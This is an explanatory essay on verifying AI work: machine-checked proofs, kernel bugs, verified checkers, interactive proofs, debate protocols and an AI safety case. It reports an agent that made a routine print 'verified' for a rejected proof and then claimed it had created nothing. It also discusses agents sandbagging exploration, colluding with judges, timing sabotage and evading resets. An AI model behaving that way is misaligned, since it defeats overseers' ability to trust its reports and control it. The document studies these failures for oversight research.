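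The code also has to compile, meaning Lean must process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same file of raw proof steps. Compiling it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

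The code must also prove *that* statement, not a different one with the same name. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement, relied only on Mathlib, and left the proof blank. Two programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found that they matched. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura illustrates one of the programs, Comparator, with a tiny challenge that leaves blanks for a number and a proof that it exceeds 37. The solution fills them with 38 and a proof.

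Last, the proof has to be valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks as they stood on the evening of the release. All 175,187 modules (separate files of code) compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one on a second pass. Sutherland also exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file of elementary steps. Because this file is only data, malicious code hidden in the Lean source could not run and interfere. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the export in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every module, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. The older copy of con-leche that came with Lean returned no result because it didn't support one construction in the proof.

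A prover could also cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then proving it in one line. Guidelines such as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore allow only Lean's standard axioms. Alpöge's theorems use three of these axioms, which make logically equivalent statements equal, let a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, and let a proof treat related objects as equal when it groups them together.

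### What people still had to rely on

Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge. The remaining trusted base was much smaller than 17 million lines, but it had several parts.

| Component | What its failure could do | Reason for relying on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's reading of the statement | Leave a valid proof of some other theorem | Experts vetted the definition before the proof existed |
| Mathlib's definitions underneath it | The same | Many mathematicians use and review them |
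| Lean's translation of the statement into the exported file | Make the checkers examine a different statement from the one people read | Separately published exports of the statement matched |
| The proof checkers | Let an invalid step through | Several checkers in different languages agreed |
| Lean's logic and three axioms | Make every statement provable, true or false | They are about as safe as standard set theory with some extra axioms |
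| Compilers, runtimes and hardware | Make a correct checker misbehave | Different people used different tools and machines |

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same family of models as the prover, so his log alone would be weaker evidence than it looks. But he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands to repeat the checks, and other people got the same results.

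No checker can settle whether the formal statement says what was intended. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause and recounts a near miss. Mathematicians leave zeta undefined at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. An early version of the statement had no exception for *s* = 1. If the value there had been 0, that version would have been trivially false.

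The Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice this at once, but mistakes in longer statements are harder to spot. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, since a false statement should have no proof, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

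The gap between a written claim and what the code proves is sometimes larger than a subtle definition. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit of the site's own 26 machine-checked files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

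The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but says he doesn't *know* them until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for understanding mathematics, but requiring it before relying on a result would rule out most of what anyone knows. A sceptic can at least test this authority on a computer with 100 gigabytes of memory.

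### Bugs in the kernel

In formal logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. A bug that lets a proof checker's kernel accept a contradiction therefore lets it accept a proof of any statement. People and AI models found several such bugs in the summer of 2026.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check some of the arguments in a complicated kind of type definition. The false proof also passed a week-old version of another checker, nanoda, which did check those arguments but had a different bug that the proof also exploited. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

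The Collatz bug was one of at least five that Lean's developers fixed in a month. In the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) covers one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) covers the Collatz bug, and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) covers three more.

| Release | What was wrong | What other checkers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 22 | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could get a false proof accepted | Comparator's method of checking was unaffected |
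| July 28 | The kernel skipped arguments in nested type definitions | Current nanoda rejected the proof; lean4lean had the same bug |
| August 21 | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| August 21 | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably lacked the bug |
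| August 21 | An overflowing counter could corrupt the kernel's memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. His post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected an error that had passed through a proof assistant's kernel. He compares such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when your own car does. The August exploits that nanoda caught, which came after his July 30 post, weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. OpenAI's models had already found that bug in the kernel, and nanoda only *would* have stopped a false proof that relied on it.

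A kernel short enough to read can still contain mistakes that its readers miss. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people had found very few serious kernel bugs over many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. The developers responded by encouraging more checkers, and their public comparison site now has 36.

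Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with the check marks that Lean gives to a correct proof. A fault in how Lean cuts up text caused this. Anyone who relies on the check marks is trusting that code as well as the kernel. Alpöge's proof compiled under one of the affected versions of Lean, so it mattered that other programs checked the exported file.

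### Proving a checker correct

Using more checkers makes it less likely that a false proof passes them all, but each may still have bugs. Breitner wanted a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Under his supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and proved it correct. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means that everything in the collection can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes all the theorems true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one.

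This seems to conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so Lean appears to have been used to prove its own consistency.

There is no conflict, because con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Hales cites work by Benjamin Werner showing that set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic can each be encoded in the other, provided the set theory has extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Con-leche's proof therefore moves trust from a program and a relatively new logic to a theory that mathematicians have studied for much longer, and the proof offers no reassurance to someone who doubts that theory.

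A system's unconditional proof of its own consistency would be worth even less. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so such a proof can't distinguish a sound system from a broken one. Similarly, grading a verifier model against its own labels can't distinguish an accurate model from an inaccurate one.

Programming mistakes are more likely to cause trouble than set theory is, and con-leche's proof is real evidence against such mistakes. The proof could still be wrong if it relied on a bug in the official kernel that checked it. That would take bad luck if the prover were honest, but a dishonest prover could do it on purpose. People can guard against this by running the proof through other checkers and reading the theorem it proves.

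Trying to prove a checker correct can also expose its bugs. Carneiro reports that verifying parts of lean4lean had already uncovered one soundness bug. But lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, which lay in a part the proof didn't yet cover.

### Below the source code

Con-leche's proof concerns its source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from that source. Ken Thompson argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that reading source code can't rule out tampering. People usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one, so a tampered compiler can pass its tampering on to the next version even when the new source is clean. It can also alter other programs it compiles, which could include a proof checker, and people could read the full source of both the checker and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

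The regress argument also applies to the layers below. Each compiler came from an earlier one, and all of them depend on the processor and its built-in code, where Thompson thought tampering would be even harder to detect.

David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is *diverse double-compiling*. To check a suspect compiler, A, which supposedly came from compiling its own published source with itself, people need a second compiler, B, with a separate history.

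1. They compile A's source with B. The machine code of the result differs from A's, because B translates in its own way, but the result should *behave* exactly as A's source specifies.
2. They use this new compiler to compile A's source again.
3. They compare the output with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, then A and the compiler from step 1 are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and the files should match. If A contains tampering that isn't in its source, the files will differ unless B has been tampered with in a matching way. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler applied it to the widely used GCC compiler and also used it to detect a deliberately corrupted compiler.

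Compiler B can be slow and have bugs elsewhere, as long as it translates this one program correctly. People no longer have to trust A outright, but they still have to believe that A and B don't share the same tampering, and that belief depends on how independent the two are. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Both compilers may also run on the same faulty processor.

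Lean's developers use a similar idea against accidental faults. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that any remaining bugs are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same ones.

### Agents that build checkers

Most software doesn't come with a proof in Lean. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, turns each program and its specification into many logical queries and sends them to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them, meaning that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer using the solution z3 returns with it, but z3 normally provides nothing to inspect for an "unsatisfiable" answer, and it has had dozens of soundness bugs.

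In November 2026 Philipp described a project in which AI agents built checkers for such answers. The agents extended z3 to write out a proof each time, then wrote programs to check these proofs. For most kinds of proof, they generated one checker from definitions in Isabelle and wrote a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. No person read the code or the proofs, about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. A person reviewed the specifications, which are about 2,500 lines in Isabelle, and their line-by-line copies in Verus, which are about as long.

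On 20 packages of code, all 3,726 of z3's answers passed. Philipp also requires a checker that doesn't depend on Verus to accept every proof. This avoids circularity, since the fast checkers help certify z3's answers and Verus used z3 to verify those checkers. But the packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's code the method would cover.

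Philipp publishes a list of what the guarantee still depends on:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers
- the front end of Verus, which interprets the Rust code and has three known soundness bugs in the version used
- the standard library of Verus
- several programs that read the input files
- the specifications and their copies
- the routines that print the verdict
- the scripts that stop agents from changing specifications or adding unproved assumptions

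Some proof obligations (logical conditions that a verifier has to establish) also remain uncertified. A separate run certified 95.9% of the obligations in Verus's standard library. For the other 87, mostly about nonlinear arithmetic and a kind of bookkeeping with real numbers, z3's answer is still the only evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the hardware or the operating system.

Philipp then planted defects to test the system. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary code around them had six gaps. Seven tests that checked nothing passed as real tests. An AI agent had altered one routine in a way that let it print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected, and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps and repeated the attacks. The fixes stopped those attacks but may not stop new ones.

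The checker's mathematics held up, but the scripts that protect its specification and the few lines that print its answer failed. Anyone relying on such a system therefore has reason to look beyond the kernel. The scripts and printing code seem dull and unimportant, so they are easy to leave off a list of trusted components.

The specifications are harder to check, because no tool can determine whether they require the right thing. Philipp points out that one specification requires only that every *accepted* proof be valid. A checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs, or copied its input to an outsider, would still satisfy it.

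### Claims that nobody can state formally

For the payment company, the useful theorem is that no patch charges a customer twice for the same order. People have to decide whether two clicks a second apart are one order or two before they can state that theorem and use a proof checker to check a proof of it. That decision depends on what customers and the company want.

Much of what the company wants from its AI systems has no such definition. A coding agent's summary of a patch should not mislead the engineer, and its redesign of the refund page should not confuse customers. People can judge both, and so can models, with some error rate, but nobody knows how to write "misleading" or "confusing" as a formula that covers the cases that matter. For such claims, a proof can establish only that the system satisfies its judge, as with the judge function of Melo and colleagues.

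## Weak verifiers that question stronger systems

People, unlike proof checkers, can judge whether a sentence in a contract is misleading, but a model can write contracts far faster than lawyers can read them. An *interactive proof* lets a verifier check a claim with only a few such judgements. A powerful but untrusted *prover* makes the claim, and a much weaker verifier asks it questions, chosen partly at random, before accepting or rejecting the claim. In AI oversight, the prover is the overseen system and the verifier is a person or a weaker model.

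An interactive proof must have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover, however clever, can get the verifier to accept a false claim with more than a small stated probability.

### How a weak verifier catches a stronger prover

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two pens that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she did. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, so a false claim survives 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

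She can run this test without seeing the colours or trusting the prover, but she has to trust her coin. A prover that could see or predict the coin flips would pass every round even if both pens were red. She also has to trust herself to remember whether she swapped the pens and to compare that correctly with the prover's answer.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single prover can, by answering an efficient verifier's questions, convince it of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time. The method turns the computation into polynomials, such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of degree *d*, meaning that their highest power is *d*, agree at no more than *d* points. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial of degree 100, and the verifier tests it at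 one point picked at random from a billion, the verifier misses the error with probability at most one in ten million.

### When human judgement is part of the computation

Shamir's theorem covers computations that someone can write out in full mathematical detail, but many tasks people want to oversee include steps that nobody can specify that way. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A legal expert has to judge whether a given record shows a violation.

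Theorists represent the expert as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. An oracle can also represent a database, such as the web. The verifier may consult it only a few times, because otherwise the expert might as well read all the records. The verifier's trusted base therefore includes the oracle as well as the coin and the small computation. Soundness now means only that the output is what the computation being verified would produce *given the oracle's answers*. If the expert misunderstands the law, even a perfect interactive proof will certify the wrong output.

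Shamir's method fails when the computation uses an oracle, because it has to evaluate every part of the computation at artificial points between the real inputs. An expert acting as the oracle can say whether clause 12 or clause 13 of a contract is fair, but has no answer for clause 12.4. A result *relativizes* if it holds whatever the oracle is, and Shamir's doesn't. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

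No single-prover proof system can do this efficiently for every computation. For example, a computation might ask an expert a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A prover can reverse the output by lying about one answer, so a verifier working alone would have to repeat nearly all the questions to have a good chance of catching the lie. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this obstacle is general.

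### Debate and the truthful opponent

A second prover can get around the obstacle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. The models make short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In the odd-or-even example, suppose debater A claims the total is even and debater B says it is odd. A has to say whether the count is odd or even in each half of the million questions. If A's total is wrong, A must be wrong about at least one half, and B says which. A then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits only one question is left, and the judge answers it. If A was right all along, the judge's answer will agree with A's no matter which halves B challenges.

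A dispute over a patch could be narrowed in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewing model that claims a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coding model traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the code uses a different version of the library from the one documented. A human can check the version number without understanding the patch.

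If the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, and this result relativizes. But debate depends heavily on one debater arguing for the truth. If both models support the same false claim, there is no dispute to narrow down. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues object that the verifier in effect starts with a powerful model on its side, while oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves trust.

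The truthful debater also has to be very capable. In the odd-or-even debate, B had to know what the expert would say to every question, and the general theorem may require an honest debater to take exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

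To gain this efficiency, the honest side gives up the gradual narrowing. It has to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, even though the judge will look at very few of them. For a patch, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The approach assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough to write down, which may not be true when a conclusion rests on a model's intuition about code.

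### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debates that zoom in step by step don't need the full argument, but they have a weakness that Barnes (2020), in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Her simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, created as a challenge to find those primes. Quick tests let the honest debater show that the number has prime factors smaller than itself without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number *k* and argues that there are no such factors below *k* and none from *k* upwards, so there are none.

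The honest debater knows that at least one of those two claims is false, but it may not know which without factoring the number, and it loses if it challenges a true one. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factors are either, but can make the argument anyway. Barnes doubted that this example would defeat debate, since the honest side has a good argument of its own, but people arguing in ordinary language often created the same situation.

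The more steps an argument has, the harder it is for an honest debater to expose a flaw in it. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the debater can only guess which, it finds the flaw on average once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge sees it object to a valid step, just as the judge would if the whole argument were sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of picking one to attack, so it doesn't need to locate the flaw in the prover's argument. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

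For the argument with one false step in 1,000, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. These numbers are consistent with exactly one step being false, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. To win, the prover would have to pick a step and show that 99.9% is wrong for it, but the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator using not much more compute than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, so the estimator must be able to adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed.

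This defence also defeats some honest provers. If all 1,000 steps are true, the estimator can still give each one 99.9%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the prover to exploit. The protocol therefore works for true claims only if the prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A long chain is unstable because every step must hold. An argument that a patch works is more stable if it rests on many separate tests and passing most of them would be enough.

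Stability affects only completeness. Without it, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but some correct work fails. For safety, rejecting correct work is better than accepting incorrect work, though people would soon stop using a verifier that rejected most correct patches.

Anyone who relies on this guarantee also relies on its mathematics. The main theorem in an early preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim *given* others instead of its overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

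### One prover and random checks

Chen and colleagues restrict the computation so that they don't need a truthful debater. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A prover then has to lie about many answers to make the output false, and random checks are good at finding frequent lies.

Their most efficient protocol for robust computations has three steps:

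1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which no longer matches if anyone changes an entry.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed output from the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

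Suppose the output can't change unless more than 5% of the listed answers do. Then if the claimed output is false, more than 5% of the answers must be false too. Each random check misses them with probability below 0.95, so 60 checks all miss them with probability below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This bound is the same for a thousand answers as for a billion.

| Share of answers a prover must falsify | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Checks for a one-in-a-million chance of missing it |
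| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 9 | 39 |
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

The fingerprint is essential because without it, the prover could wait to hear which entries the verifier wanted, answer those truthfully, and lie about the rest. Relying on the fingerprint means trusting the cryptography behind it and assuming the prover lacks the computing power to break it.

Requiring robustness is reasonable when the oracle is a person. Chen and colleagues point out that people make mistakes, so an output wouldn't mean much if one mistaken answer could reverse it. They suggest that designers could often make a task robust by rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

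That suggestion doesn't help much with looking for a single serious flaw, one of the most important kinds of oversight. Suppose 11 lawyers each judge every clause of a 1,000-clause contract, and a prover claims that the majority finds no clause unfair. If one clause is unfair and all 11 lawyers say so, the prover can hide it by falsifying six of the 11,000 answers. The verifier would need more than 4,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of the six. A single lawyer could read the whole contract with 1,000 judgements, and an honest opponent in a debate could point to the clause. The payment company mostly worries about one bad line in a large patch, so dropping the truthful debater would be a real loss for it.

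Chen and colleagues have another protocol that doesn't need robustness and queries the oracle only once, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. Engineers can convert a database into that form but not a lawyer, for the same reason Shamir's method failed.

Both protocols also need a description of the computation, even if the verifier is too weak to carry it out. To turn "Decide whether this patch is a good idea" into such a description, somebody must break it into definite questions and give a rule for combining the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

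### Rewinding the prover

Interrogators question suspects separately so that the suspects can't adjust their stories to match. A company that runs the overseen system on its own machines can do something similar with a single model. It can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. The restored model has no memory of the earlier question.

Guan and colleagues use this in what they call a *rewindable interactive proof*. As before, the computation must be robust and the prover must answer every oracle question. The prover writes these answers and a record of the whole computation in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many positions so that a few reads can reveal an inconsistency. Before each read, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment just after it fixed what it wrote. The verifier uses some reads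 to test whether the record leads to the claimed output, and others to recover a random sample of answers to compare with the oracle's.

Since the prover never learns what else the verifier has asked, it can't tailor its answers, and the protocol needs no fingerprint or cryptography. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage because AI is making cryptographic assumptions less secure. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that are still under review. If correct, these results would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

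The new assumption is that the prover has no memory outside the state the verifier restores. Guan and colleagues stress that external storage breaks the guarantee. A coding agent with write access to a shared log or a remote server might leave itself a note about an earlier question. The trusted base therefore includes the software and hardware that save and restore the model and isolate it from everything else. That isolation seems achievable for a model that only reads and writes text, but it would be hard to be sure of it for an agent with network access and dozens of tools.

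To measure the work required, Guan and colleagues adapted an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that receives only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and returned whether most of its predictions were a particular digit. The number of predictions ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

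The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, whatever the size of the computation, and had at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false output. That number stayed constant because the typical computation could tolerate false answers to about 31% of its questions at every size. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

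The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it's an easy case. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated the result of a simple majority vote without a prover, by sampling the classifier. The protocol is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they haven't tested it on such a task. It's also unclear how many real oversight tasks are robust.

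### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a company would have to show if it relied on debate. It concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which staff reset the datacentre.

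The company trains the agent through debate and continues to do so during use, with debates about each of its answers and actions. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game, so that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays the game this well is mostly honest, giving wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
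3. Continued training stops the error rate from rising past a stated limit during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The claim that training has succeeded depends on what Buhl and colleagues call *exploration guarantees*. A model might deliberately avoid trying some good strategies during training, such as counterarguments it would prefer people not to learn about, so that training never reinforces them. The debates would then seem to have settled down while the model was holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out, including methods that examine the model's internals, but say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

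The claim that good play means honesty assumes that obfuscated arguments don't win. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for this, which requires the stability condition. In their diagram, they leave a blank space for evidence that real research questions satisfy this condition. They add that prover-estimator debate might not catch a prover that used one word in different senses in different subclaims.

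It also assumes good human input, meaning that judges are right often enough about the small questions at the ends of debates. In practice, a model would imitate the human judges, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. The company would be trusting both the judges and the model that imitates them, which might itself scheme or collude with the agent.

Nobody knows the answers to the questions being debated, so the error rate in this argument doesn't come from counting mistakes. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and have people judge them all. They want a proof that debate gives roughly the same answers as this process, but they only hypothesise that the process's answers are true. The process would be far too large to run, so the hypothesis is one of the layers that the company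 would have to trust without direct verification.

### Tolerating a bounded rate of errors

The claim about unacceptable outcomes offers a different way to end a series of checks. If people know that errors are rare enough and each does limited damage, they can accept the remaining errors without adding another verifier. For example, a bank that refunds mistaken charges accepts that some will occur.

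Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a *low-stakes* setting from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The stakes are low if *ρk* is small compared with everything at risk, where *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before the next retraining can correct it. If the payment company's agent handles refunds of up to $50 and is retrained every 200 refunds, at most $10,000 is at risk between corrections. If the agent can also delete the customer database, *ρ* is roughly the value of the company, so *ρk* is large even if the agent is retrained after every decision.

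Retraining doesn't remove the errors that the debates miss, and those errors add up. At an error rate of 0.1%, a million refunds of $50 would include about 1,000 mistakes, costing up to $50,000 in total. The company may well accept that loss, but it has to budget for it.

Sabotaging research presumably takes more than one bad action, because a paper must pass several debates before anyone uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage needs ten bad actions in one run, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average. If errors happen independently, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that chose when to make errors could sabotage one run in ten with the same average error rate, by behaving perfectly in nine runs and taking ten bad actions in the tenth.

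A low average error rate therefore protects much less against a scheming system than against a careless one. The sketch deals with this by assuming that every error is as harmful as it can be, and by relying on the resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. Buhl and colleagues concede that an agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model and reason alike.

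The argument fails in high-stakes settings, where one action could be catastrophic. Retraining after such an action is too late, so the company would need to show in advance that the agent won't behave differently when a real opportunity arises. Buhl and colleagues say the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They also judge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, even for the limited setting they describe.

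Systematic human error is a problem whether the stakes are high or low. Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates, but if judges share a bias, such as believing optimistic claims about new safety methods too readily, training rewards the agent for exploiting it. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the judges still have the same bias.

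## Human judgement as the last check

Calling the judges in a debate biased assumes that someone knows the right verdict. That assumption makes sense when the question is whether a safety method works, but less so when it is whether a refund policy is fair, because there may be no right answer apart from what people think.

Human verdicts have two roles in oversight. An engineer's verdict on whether a patch charges customers twice is an *instrument* for detecting a fact that doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks, so it can be wrong. The verdict of the company and its customers on whether two clicks a second apart should count as one order or two may be the *standard*, in which case nothing else could show that it is mistaken. It is easy to confuse these roles when arguing for human oversight. The fact that only people can say what they want is a reason to let them set the standard, but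 not a reason to rely on them to find bugs.

### Approvals, second thoughts and split panels

A person's approval of an AI's work can combine a prediction that the work will function with a report of what the person wants. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent for a discount page, tries it and approves it. If the page crashes a month later, on the first day of a sale, the prediction was wrong. If the page works but the owner later decides that discounts hurt the shop's image, the approval was still an accurate report of what the owner wanted at the time. Anyone who trains or tests a model on such approvals can't tell the prediction from the preference without asking separately whether the page works and whether the owner wants it.

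Suppose a rater compares two chatbot replies to someone whose business is failing and prefers the more encouraging one, but a day later would choose the blunter one. If the rater has since learned that the encouraging reply got the bankruptcy rules wrong, the first verdict rested on a factual mistake. If the rater has only thought for longer, designers could treat the later verdict as the standard and the first as a prediction of it. They could then measure the error rate of first verdicts by asking a sample of raters again and counting the reversals. But further reflection might reverse the verdict again, or the result might depend on which argument the rater considered first. Somebody then has to decide how much reflection is enough, which is another value judgement.

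A panel that splits six to four on whether a log contains a double charge has at least four members who are wrong, and a closer look at the log will show which. If it splits six to four on whether a chatbot should mention that a rival shop is cheaper, all ten may be reporting their own views accurately. Taking the majority view is then a way of deciding, which needs a different justification from averaging out measurement errors. (If the question is what most customers would accept, it is factual again, and the panel is a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample.)

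*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker counts it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the maker's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would look at the context more than at a fixed ratio. The maker, the employer and the court agree on the arithmetic but apply different standards, so a human overseer who sides with one of them hasn't made a measurement error. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another legal procedure.

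Philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that even a unanimous, considered verdict on fairness may be wrong. That is a good reason to keep such verdicts open to revision, but it doesn't provide a better way to check them.

### How often people miss a defect

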